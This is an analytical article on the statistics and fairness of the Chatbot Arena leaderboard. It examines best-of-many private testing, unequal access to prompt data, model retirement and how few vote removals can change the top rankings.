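If a company tests 27 variants and each gets 3,000 votes, *s* is 347.4/√3,000, or about 6.3 points. That is roughly half the ± figure Arena would show beside the score. The true spread *t* is unknown, so the table includes several values. The table is an illustration, not an estimate of what Meta gained.

| True spread *t*, in points | Winner's lead over the average variant | Luck | Real difference |
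|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 15 | 33 | 5 | 28 |

As the variants become more different, the lead grows but the part due to luck shrinks, because a lucky variant is less likely to beat one that voters prefer. Fewer votes increase that part. With 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum Arena now sets, *s* rises to 11 points, and luck accounts for 22 points of the lead if the variants are identical and 13 points if *t* is 15.

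Arena's confidence intervals don't account for any of this, because the calculation doesn't include how many other variants a provider tried. For the best of 27 identical variants, the 95% interval would lie entirely above the true score about half the time, compared with one time in forty for a single variant. If *t* is 15, this would happen about one time in ten.

### A hundred points or eleven

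Singh and colleagues gave a much larger figure than these. They simulated a family of variants whose scores average 1,200, drew between 1 and 50 at random, kept the highest score, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. Their preprint's main text reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but an appendix on the same simulation gives 50 points from 20 variants.

A gain of 100 points from 10 draws and a gain of 50 points from 20 draws can't come from the same settings. The first requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, while the second requires only about 27. The choice of spread largely determines the gain, and LMArena's main objection is that the authors chose it arbitrarily instead of basing it on the actual platform.

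That objection seems right to me as far as it goes, and there is a further problem.

According to the main text, the simulation samples the variants' true scores and involves no votes, so none of the 100 points is measurement error. It demonstrates the undisputed point that the best of ten quite different models is better than the average one.

LMArena ran its own simulation, and the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* describes the approach. The simulation started from real Arena data and entered identical variants, so any gain had to be luck. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the winner's score was about 11 points too high. The bell-curve formula gives 14 points, and ties may explain the difference, because they make scores vary less than the formula assumes. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points in their appendix, partly because they replace *c*(*N*) with a simpler expression, √(2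 ln *N*), that is always somewhat too large. When the two sides estimate the same quantity, their results therefore differ by less than 7 points.

LMArena calls a boost of this size minimal, and it is certainly too small to turn a weak model into a leader. But only 7 points separated first place from second on the text leaderboard in November 2026, so an 11-point boost from luck could easily have reversed their order.

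Later summaries of the work still report the bias but leave out the two large figures. The abstract by Singh and colleagues for NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, still mentions the 27 variants but attributes them to "one provider" instead of Meta and gives no gain in points. The conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues keep the count of private models but also omit the 100-point claim.

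LMArena also argues that the bias quickly goes to zero as new users vote. The bias does shrink, but how fast depends on whether LMArena keeps the votes from private testing. If it does, new votes only dilute them. A model with 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 from after its release keeps 60% of its original luck, so a 13-point advantage falls to about 8. With 27,000 votes from after the release, about 1 point is left. If LMArena drops the old votes, the advantage from luck disappears at once, but the score has a wider confidence interval. Either way, a score advertised on launch day doesn't yet reflect the new votes.

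### Two copies of Aya Vision

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real platform. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

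LMArena complains that the paper left out the confidence intervals LMArena had provided. It puts the identical copies at 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20, while the paper gives the second copy 1,052. Intervals that wide suggest roughly 600 votes for one copy and 1,200 for the other. Two identical copies measured this loosely should differ by about 14 points on average, so chance can easily explain a gap of 15 or 17.

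LMArena presents this trial as a rebuttal, but publishing the best of several versions raises a provider's score whenever the versions' scores differ by chance, as they did here. A provider that published only the higher of the two scores would have gained about 8 points over their average. The trial shows how the gain arises, but it is weak evidence about the usual size of the gain because it consists of one pair of copies with few votes.

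Chance is a less convincing explanation for the 38-point gap between the two 32B variants. If their intervals were about as wide as those of the small copies, the gap had a margin of error of about ±34 points, so it just passes the usual test for a real difference. Voters probably preferred one variant, though perhaps by much less than 38 points.

### When voters really prefer the winner

LMArena defends the part of the gain that doesn't come from luck. It argues that any non-trivial boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing".

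This argument mostly works as a defense of a preference ranking. Suppose a company tests 27 variants whose true scores have a spread of 15 points, and releases the winner. On average, the winner's true score with voters is 28 points higher than the typical variant's, and everyone who uses it benefits. Its published score is only 5 points too high.

Publishing the best of many privately tested versions makes the score a much less reliable measure of capability. Suppose half of the variance in what voters like comes from accuracy and half from tone and enthusiasm. Picking the best of 27 versions then adds about 14 points from accuracy and 14 from tone and enthusiasm, but the leaderboard shows only the total. Testing many versions is an efficient way to find what voters enjoy, and style control removes only part of that appeal, as with Meta's experimental Maverick.

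Companies that test many variants also gain an advantage over companies that don't. Singh and colleagues simulate two providers, A and B, where B's variants are better on average. A tests several variants and publishes the best, while B submits only one, and A ends up ahead. In the example with 27 variants and a spread of 15 points, A would typically finish about 8 points ahead even if its variants were 25 points worse on average.

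Yet the leaderboard would be roughly right about the two released models. A's winner really is about 3 points better liked than B's typical variant, and the other 5 points are luck. But it would be a mistake to conclude that A makes better models, because B probably has a variant that would beat A's winner and hasn't identified it. Arena defends the practice by assuming that users care about the released model, while Singh and colleagues care more about whether the contest was fair. Both concerns are reasonable, but a buyer has more use for knowing how good the released model is.

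### Who could test, and how much

LMArena says every provider had the same opportunity to test models privately, which, if true, would greatly weaken the fairness complaint. It says its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024 and any provider could submit as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting. By its account, larger labs submit more models because they develop more of them.

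Singh and colleagues call the policy "unstated", which is too strong because the rules were on a public page. But in the same reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future version that all providers may test multiple variants, so the old version evidently hadn't made this clear. Cohere, a regular entrant, learned about the practice in conversation eight months after the rules were published.

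LMArena adds that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is decent evidence that LMArena didn't turn smaller companies away once they asked. It is weak evidence about the earlier period, because Cohere had run no private tests before then. Cohere also entered some of these models to study the practice. The researchers' script found only six Cohere variants across the main and vision arenas, so it may have missed some tests, although LMArena's count covers a slightly longer period.

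Developers with equal permission to test models privately won't all use it equally. A university group with one finished model gains nothing from the right to test 27. Arena's capacity is also limited, so it has to decide how many variants to accept when several large companies ask at once. The Decoder quotes Arena as saying that it tries to satisfy all requests, but that isn't a rule outsiders can check.

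### Arena's rules in October 2026

Arena first replied publicly to the paper by saying that it publishes a score only for the model a provider releases, so providers can't just report their highest score from testing. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this doesn't address the complaint, which is that a provider can test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score. Arena's safeguard, if it works, only stops a company from attaching one variant's score to another.

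As of October 2026, Arena still lets providers choose which privately tested variant to publish. It tests a model anonymously until the rating settles or the provider withdraws the model, then gives the provider the results privately and removes the model. Providers may test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". Arena states no maximum and does not require them to publish the scores of variants they abandon. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* set out the same procedure in April 2026. That version also let the provider of a public model choose its system prompt, the instructions a model gets before a conversation starts, but the October version no longer mentions this.

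If a provider releases a model after anonymous testing, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until it has collected "enough" fresh votes. In 2025, LMArena had planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current rule applies regardless of how many models the provider tested, but Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

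The preliminary tag warns readers but doesn't show how large the problem might be, because a score gets the same tag whether the provider tested one variant or thirty. Arena also doesn't say that it drops the votes from private testing when it removes the tag. If it keeps them, some of the luck remains in the score. In July 2026 Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward. It gave no reason, so the change may have had nothing to do with private testing, but it shows that Arena can base a score only on later votes.

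Singh and colleagues ask Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a provider can test, for example to three at a time. Willison asks for a footnote beside each leading model listing the number of variants its maker tried and the scores of those it didn't release.

Limiting the number of variants a provider can test privately would help if the limit covered the whole run-up to a release. With three variants instead of 27 and a spread of 15 points, the winner's expected lead falls from 33 points to 14, about 2 of which are due to luck. A limit of three at a time would be much weaker, because a provider could discard those three and test three more, reaching 27 after nine rounds.

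Publishing every variant's score would be more useful, since readers could then correct for luck. If the scores of 27 variants had a standard deviation of about 16 points, and chance error alone would produce about 6, the true standard deviation would be about 15. A reader could then roughly estimate the winner's true score by subtracting 5 points. Collecting fresh votes would also remove the luck, but readers wouldn't learn that the company had tried 26 other variants to find one that voters liked this much.

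Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as letting the public try models that are still in development. If Arena published the scores from private tests, some companies might stop bringing it unreleased models, because they may not want competitors to see how their failed attempts did. Arena could probably reduce that risk by waiting until the release and publishing the scores without the code names.

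Arena already has a stricter rule for public models than for unreleased ones. Once it starts testing a public model, it will not pause or stop, and it publishes the score whether or not the provider likes it. A provider that enters the same model a week before release can see the score first and withdraw the model.

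## Unequal access to arena data, and the retirement of models

Every battle sends one prompt to two models, and a company that runs its model on its own servers receives the prompts sent to it. The company keeps these prompts even if it withdraws a privately tested variant. It learns more about what voters ask when it enters more variants and when Arena picks them more often. Singh and colleagues measured this with Cohere's own entries. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant in the arena and 19.4% with three.

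Developers of open models often don't receive the prompts people send to their models, because another company may host them. These developers have to use the data Arena publishes, or ask for 20% of the data from their own models' battles. A company that hosts its own model sees only the prompts and its model's answers, so it has to get the votes from Arena. LMArena's 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered providers conversations containing their model's answers on request, and up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model. According to its current rules, Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models to help providers improve them, but the rules no longer give a percentage.

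### Who received the data

Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of arena data from the battle counts on Arena's leaderboard between January 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, and all proprietary models together had 61.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download under licenses usually with some restrictions, together had 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%.

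LMArena replied that open models had 40.9%, and that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The researchers had included those models but reported them separately. Their two open categories add up to 38.6%, about 2 points below LMArena's figure, and counting on different dates could easily explain the difference.

Comparing two companies with 83 models exaggerates the split, since Google and OpenAI each had many models on the board. Of the 243 models in the study, 119 were proprietary. Each of these received about 0.52% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open-source one. The gap between organizations is much larger. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, which is 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. Meta is in the first group even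 though its models on the board were open-weight.

In another respect, the estimates are too low. Singh and colleagues call them shares of prompts, but they add up to 100%, so they must be shares of model appearances. Each prompt goes to two models, so if Arena paired models at random, a company with 20.4% of the appearances would have seen about 37% of the prompts. The leaderboard's counts also appear to leave out private battles. Including them would raise the shares most for the companies that tested the most variants.

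### A third of a day's battles

The same researchers looked at sampling rates, meaning the share of a day's battles in which a model appears. They used the battles their script had collected between January and March 2025, and took each provider's highest rate for any one model on any one day:

| Provider | Model | Battles that day | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (unreleased) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
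| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (unreleased) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (unreleased) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16.2% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (unreleased) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (unreleased) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

These samples are small, so the true rate for GPT-4.5 that day could have been anything from about 25% to 44%, and Reka's could have been as high as 7%. Taking the highest value also favors companies with many models in the arena, because they have more chances to get a high value by luck. But a model with a true rate of 10% would almost never appear in 34 out of 100 battles by chance. About 38 public models were still getting regular battles that spring, and if the battles had been split equally among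 them, each model would have appeared in about 5%.

Much of the difference comes from a model's age. GPT-4.5 was one day old, and five of the eight peaks belong to unreleased variants. Cohere's own public models in the sample never got above 4.1%, while its unreleased ones reached 10.9%. A new model's score is very uncertain, so there is a good statistical case for showing it more often to collect votes quickly. But age doesn't explain why Google's unreleased model appeared three times as often as Cohere's.

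LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. That is reasonable for a free website, but it also means that companies already at the top collect the most prompts. Arena's April 2026 rules still mentioned increased sampling for new or leading models, but the October version doesn't.

Singh and colleagues would prefer a rule that Arena's own researchers proposed in their founding paper. It picks each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty about that pair:

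$$P(\text{pair}) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}} - \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n+1}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times the pair has met and *σ*² is the variance of its results. The difference shrinks as *n* grows, so with equal variances, a pair that has met 100 times is about 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as a pair that has met 10,000 times. New models would still get a large share of battles under this rule, but each would lose that advantage as its votes accumulated, even if it led the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that Arena was using the rule.

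### Learning from last month's prompts

Many arena prompts repeat earlier ones, which makes an arena easier to prepare for than it would be if users always wrote new prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number of prompts by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% if near-duplicates are counted.

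Cohere saw only a small part of the traffic, so a company with more of it would probably have found more repeats. But a repeated prompt doesn't always affect the scores. Arena strengthened its filter in July 2025 and now keeps only a limited number of votes for the most common 0.5% of prompts, so a provider gains little by improving its answers to those. It can still learn from arena prompts which languages, subjects and kinds of request to prepare for, without training on them. It can use them to decide how much mathematics or Russian to put into its training data, or to write similar questions.

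To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) a model with 7 billion parameters, the base for one of Cohere's Command models. Their three versions differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. They trained each version for 1,300 steps, with 128 examples per step.

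They then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's researchers had selected from real conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and chose a winner. The versions also took MMLU, the multiple-choice test:

| Arena data in the mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
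| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance can't explain the rise from 23.5%, though the last step, from 42.7% to 49.9%, is less certain. On MMLU, the 30% version lost about 2 points, which is probably a real loss, but the 70% version did about as well as the version with no Arena data. MMLU scores therefore didn't decline steadily as the share of Arena data grew.

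LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model judge and no human votes, and that the experiment therefore doesn't support a claim of a 112% gain on the arena itself. It is right about the number. A jump from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 204 points on Arena's scale, and nobody has shown that fine-tuning on Arena data gains anything like that with human voters. But ArenaHard's selling point is that it predicts Arena's ranking, with a reported correlation of 98.6%. It would be odd if a large improvement on it meant nothing for the live site. (The correlation describes how the test ranks existing models. It could well be weaker for a model trained to do well on this kind of prompt.)

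It is less clear whether the experiment demonstrates overfitting. Singh and colleagues note that the gain on ArenaHard didn't carry over to MMLU, which fits the definition. But MMLU is multiple choice, and a model can become much better at explaining, planning or writing without choosing more correct answers. The version trained without Arena data may have been poor at open-ended conversation, in which case training on real users' requests made it a better chatbot in general. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed open-ended prompts from a source other than Arena. If the 70% version had improved only on Arena's prompts, the case for overfitting would be strong.

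The experiment also can't show what companies do with the prompts. Singh and colleagues think that leading companies probably use them, and that some could have 5 to 10 times as much Arena data as the experiment used. That seems plausible, because Arena shares conversations to improve models. A model trained this way may work very well for people whose requests resemble Arena's, but not everyone's do. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer, and a limit of 12,000 characters kept out long documents.

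### How many models Arena had retired

A model stops collecting prompts when Arena retires it. Arena's current rules give three examples of reasons to retire a model: it is no longer publicly accessible, its maker has released a newer one in the same series, or several providers offer models that are cheaper and strictly better. An earlier version of the rules joined its conditions with "and/or", which made it impossible to check whether Arena was following its own rules, as Singh and colleagues complained.

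*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 205 of the 243 public models as silently retired because they averaged 10 or fewer battles (presumably per day) between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired.

The two counts seem to overlap. Singh and colleagues report that 64% of the 205 silently retired models were open, which would be 131 models, but the whole study had only 124 open models. Their percentages are consistent if the 205 includes most of the models on Arena's list, plus about 168 that had stopped getting battles without appearing there. Those 168 are still more than three times the official number.

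About 88% of open-weight and 89% of open-source models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Most of these inactive models were probably old or weak, and there is little point in asking users to judge them. Singh and colleagues suggest retiring the bottom 30% of each category once the scores settle, so that every category loses the same share of its models. This would keep some open models in the arena over better proprietary ones, which is a drawback for users who want good answers.

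Arena has since addressed part of the complaint. It promised to mark retired models, and its policy has provided for a public list of them since June 2025. The list covers models retired from battle mode, so it might omit models that Arena still offers but hardly ever picks. Singh and colleagues had asked for the list to include those models too.

### How a retired model distorts the ranking

A retired model's record stays fixed while users' prompts keep changing. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was retired in 2023 has a score based on almost no Russian prompts. Retiring a model also affects the scores of those that remain.

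Singh and colleagues show this with a simulation of four models, A to D, and two kinds of prompt. The chance that one model beats another is fixed for each kind. On the first kind, D loses to B 90% of the time and to C 70% of the time, but on the second it beats B 80% of the time and C 90%. A beats D 60% of the time on the first kind and 80% on the second. The first 1,000 battles use mostly the first kind of prompt, and over the next 1,000 the mix shifts toward the second. In one run all four models stay to the end, and in the other D is retired halfway.

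D's retirement moved A and D down the ranking and B and C up, compared with keeping D throughout. B and C kept their early wins against D and were never compared with it on the prompts where it would have beaten them. A missed the easy wins it could have had against D in the second half.

A simplified version makes the size of the effect visible. Suppose the first 1,000 battles use only the first kind of prompt and the next 1,000 only the second, with all available pairs meeting equally often in each half. The Bradley-Terry calculation then gives these average results, in points behind the leader:

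| Model | D stays | D retires, every vote counts equally | D retires, every pair counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 22 | 56 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 84 | 68 | 84 |
| D | 66 | 207 | 224 |

If model D stays in the arena throughout, the ranking is A, B, D, C. If D is retired halfway through, the ranking becomes B, A, C, D, and D falls from 66 points behind the leader to more than 200 behind.

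The win rates in this example are invented and extreme. Users' questions would have to change dramatically for a model that loses nine battles in ten to start winning four in five. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on how much real results drift. It studies 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that hadn't changed, such as dated versions of GPT-4. From January to August 2024, the stronger model of a pair won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend. A total change of more than about 2 points in either direction over those months is unlikely.

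This result is reassuring about the average pair, but it doesn't rule out the problem in the simulation, where some models gain as others lose. Chen and colleagues note that changes in individual pairs could cancel out in their average. Their data also end in August 2024. The stronger model's share did fall in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes.

They did find a large rise in "both are bad" votes. For the same two models, the share of these votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Counting these votes as ties, as Chen and colleagues do in their own ratings, shrinks the rating gaps between models, but retired models keep the wider gaps from when they were active. At the rates they report for 2024, a typical stronger model's lead would fall from about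 83 points in January to 65 in August, even though users who chose a winner preferred it as often as before.

Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in the arena as a fixed reference. When they tested this on 18 models, the share of "both are bad" votes in those models' battles rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month, or 0.2 after they subtracted the trend in battles between other models. Arena could do something similar for the ranking by occasionally bringing back a few retired models, as it once did with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Many older models are no longer available from their makers, but open-weight models are better suited to this because anyone with a copy can still run them.

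### Could the network of battles break apart?

Singh and colleagues also warn that retiring models could break the chain of battles that links two groups of models, so that scores in one group would no longer be comparable with scores in the other. The score calculation also fails if one group has won every battle against the other, because the best fit then places them infinitely far apart.

Their second simulation has seven models and 2,000 battles. When any model can meet any other, the ranking matches the true strengths. When each model can meet only a few of the others, the four weakest models are misranked. This happens because errors add up when models are compared through a chain of other models. In the restricted version, A beat B in 266 of 437 battles, which implies a lead of 77 points on Arena's scale, while the true lead was 60. A model three such steps away could be off by about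 30 points by chance.

This seems much less of a threat to the real Arena. It keeps using the old battles of retired models, as its changelog confirmed in August 2025, so retirement doesn't break any existing links. New models are compared with current ones, which have already been compared with older ones. The links between old and new models would break only if Arena replaced all its models at about the same time. The network also used to be dense. In the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 106 unchanged models formed 2,231 pairs, about 40% of all possible pairs, with an average of more than 500 battles per pair.

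### What reweighting can and can't correct

Arena tries to correct for unequal sampling by giving less weight to votes on pairs that meet often. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives the weight of a vote as 1 divided by the fraction of all votes that went to that pair. If model A has met model B 10,000 times and model C 500 times, a vote between A and C counts 20 times as much as one between A and B, so both pairs have the same total influence.

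Arena needs the weights because the Bradley-Terry formula only approximates how users vote. If the formula were exact, showing a model more often would only make its score more precise. With the weights, Arena's high sampling rates for leading models probably do little to bias their scores. The weights also make the scores noisier, because a few votes on a rarely shown pair can have a large effect.

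Weighting the votes can't correct the ranking in the simplified four-model example, because D has no votes on the second kind of prompt. Counting every pair equally, as Arena's method does, increases B's false lead over A from 22 points to 56. The remaining models meet each other more often after D leaves, so equal weighting gives more influence to D's old battles. If D had answered a modest number of prompts of the second kind before it left, Arena could have ranked the models separately on each kind, as it does for languages and subjects, or combined the results according to today's mix of prompts.

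Reweighting also does not change who receives the prompts. A company whose model appears in a third of a day's battles gets a third of that day's prompts through that model alone, however little each vote counts. Arena would have to show models more equally or share conversations more widely to even out access.

### No new count since 2025

Nobody outside Arena seems to have repeated the estimate of data shares since 2025. Singh and colleagues kept the 61.4% figure for proprietary models in their conference slides later that year, but it still covered the period up to April 2025.

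In its 2025 policy, LMArena promised to make such checks easier by sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July of that year, with the models' names. In its current policy, Arena says that it releases "a fraction of the data collected" and that anyone can use this data to audit the leaderboard. In February 2026, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) described a set of about 136,000 votes from April to July 2025 as the most recent public release. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) still used that set for its newer models in October. That set and an older log of 1.8 million votes together amount to about a fifth of the number of votes now behind the text leaderboard.

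*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) had the same limits in September. It fitted its own scores to the 2025 votes without reproducing Arena's full production system, and it lacked complete records of privately tested models. Arena publishes a vote count for each model on the board, so an outsider could at least update the public shares by adding up each company's counts. Those totals would still leave out private battles, and an unreleased model had the highest sampling rate in the 2025 sample.

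## How few votes can change a ranking

The public sets of Arena votes are too old to check today's scores, but they can still show how much a ranking depends on particular votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing two particular votes from a set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena (0.003% of the total) puts a different model in first place.

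Huang and colleagues asked what happens if somebody who can see every vote removes the most damaging ones. Their result doesn't show that first place is a matter of luck, which the confidence interval deals with, or that anyone with two spare votes could rig it. A cheat can't remove other people's votes, and has to add dishonest ones and get them past the site's defenses.

### Finding the two votes

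There are about 1.65 billion ways to pick two votes out of 57,477, and far more ways to pick ten, so nobody can try them all. Huang and colleagues estimate how much each vote influences the gap between two models. In the simplest case, where the opponents' scores stay fixed, removing one vote changes a model's score by about

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{p-h}{\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of winning that battle under the Bradley-Terry formula, and *h* is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. The sum runs over all the model's battles. Removing a loss helps most when the model was the strong favorite. For a model with 5,000 battles, mostly against evenly matched opponents, removing a loss adds about 0.125 points if the model had a 90% chance of winning that battle, compared with about 0.07 if the battle was even.

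The full method starts with the two closest models on either side of a cutoff, such as first and second place, and sorts the votes by their influence on the gap between the two models' scores. It then removes the most influential votes and recalculates all the scores together to get a new ranking. This takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

Huang and colleagues recalculated the ranking, so every change they report really happens. But their search can miss smaller sets of votes, because it adds up the influence of each vote separately, and several votes can have a larger combined effect than that sum. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports a similar search on the same 57,477 votes. It had to remove five votes, compared with two for Huang and colleagues, or reverse three. On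 votes about web pages, it had to remove 179, compared with 18. The two teams may have handled ties differently, but each count is best read as the size of the smallest set that a particular search found.

In both decisive votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker open model. One user asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred an unfinished answer from Vicuna-13B. The other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV, and preferred a list of general AI projects from StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which favored GPT-4's answer each time.

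So the two votes were probably poor ones. But the method picks out upsets, and any large collection of votes contains some. The other version of GPT-4 must also have lost some votes to weaker models, and removing a few of those would probably have put it back in front.

### A lead of almost nothing

Huang and colleagues also removed votes at random. The top model in Chatbot Arena stayed first in 77 of 100 trials when they dropped 1% of the votes, about 575, and in 97 of 100 when they dropped 0.1%. In each of the other eight collections they tested, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials when they dropped 1%.

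The top two models were nearly tied, even though the leader stayed first in 77 trials out of 100. Losing a random 1% of the votes shifts the gap between two scores by only about a tenth of its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. If such a small shift reverses the order 23 times in 100, the gap was only about 0.07 standard errors, and the chance that the leader was really the better-liked model was about 53%. So small a gap is unsurprising, since both models were versions of GPT-4 released less than three months apart.

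The rest of the leaderboard had similar near-ties. Removing one vote changed which model was tenth, and removing another changed which was twentieth. Changing the top three required removing 29 votes.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the narrow margin by removing the leader's closest rivals. After they took out every battle involving the second-place model, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. After they took out the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. Taking out these models widened the leader's margin without improving the voters or their prompts.

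A reader who checked the confidence intervals would already have treated the two GPT-4 models as tied. Huang and colleagues reply that rankings based on intervals are fragile too, because removing 29 votes from Chatbot Arena changed the group of models tied for first. But a tiny shift in one interval can let another model into the group, so this result is less worrying than it sounds.

Their better argument is that the intervals assume independent votes from the population of interest. In practice, one person may vote many times, and people with similar tastes may ask similar questions. If so, the intervals are too narrow. The removal test doesn't need this assumption, but it can't measure how much too narrow the intervals are.

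Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a much stricter standard, under which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. They also found that reversing 30 votes chosen to do the most damage changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs in the whole ranking of 64 models, and 30 random changes had almost no effect. They don't think a fragile result makes the data invalid, and they recommend responding to one with cautious reporting, more votes or a delayed update.

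### Why MT-bench looks sturdier

Huang and colleagues ran the same test on several other collections, including two from sports:

| Collection | Judges | Votes or matches | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Users | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
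| WebDev Arena | Users | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.67% |
| Men's tennis | None | 278 | 6 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, designed to separate models on skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Its human votes came from 58 expert judges, mostly graduate students. Removing 92 of those votes put Claude v1 ahead of GPT-4. Huang and colleagues think MT-bench rankings are harder to change than arena rankings because of the benchmark's questions and judges. Arena users ask whatever they like, and a request for a movie recommendation may reveal little about which of two strong models is better.

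Both explanations are plausible, but the table supports them less than it seems to. The MT-bench ranking based on a language model's votes was also fairly sturdy, even without expert judges. So was the tennis ranking, which involved no carefully written questions.

Tennis and MT-bench both have few competitors. With six models on MT-bench, the average model takes part in a third of the votes, compared with about 3% for the 64 models in the Chatbot Arena collection. Closing the same gap in scores therefore takes roughly ten times as large a share of the votes on MT-bench, which makes its 2.74% comparable to about 0.26% on Chatbot Arena. That is still far more than Chatbot Arena's 0.003%, but GPT-4 must have had a clear lead over Claude v1, while Chatbot Arena's top two were almost tied.

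Better judges would probably still help, because fewer careless votes would widen any real gap between two models. Huang and colleagues also suggest asking voters how confident they are, filtering out uninformative prompts and sending specialized questions to people who can judge the answers.

### What first place tells a buyer

Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead on the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 was much more certain than the GPT-4 lead. If chance were the only source of error, there would be about an 89% probability that people liked Carbon better than the second-place model, compared with 53% for the higher-ranked version of GPT-4 over the other. These figures do not account for any luck left over from private testing.

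If Carbon's opponents were evenly matched with it and every vote counted equally, removing about 84 of its wins would erase Carbon's lead. That is 2% of Carbon's 4,262 votes but only 0.0009% of the 9.2 million votes behind the leaderboard. Carbon's lead is much safer than the GPT-4 lead, but it looks more fragile as a percentage of all votes because that percentage depends mostly on how many votes the other models have received. Removing about 275 of Carbon's wins would drop it below Claude Opus 4.6, which was in seventh place, 24 points behind.

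Collecting more votes would make it clearer which of two models voters prefer, but it wouldn't necessarily make the ranking less sensitive to removing a small share of the votes. If there were ten times as many votes and the gap in scores stayed the same, closing the gap would require removing about ten times as many votes, which is the same share.

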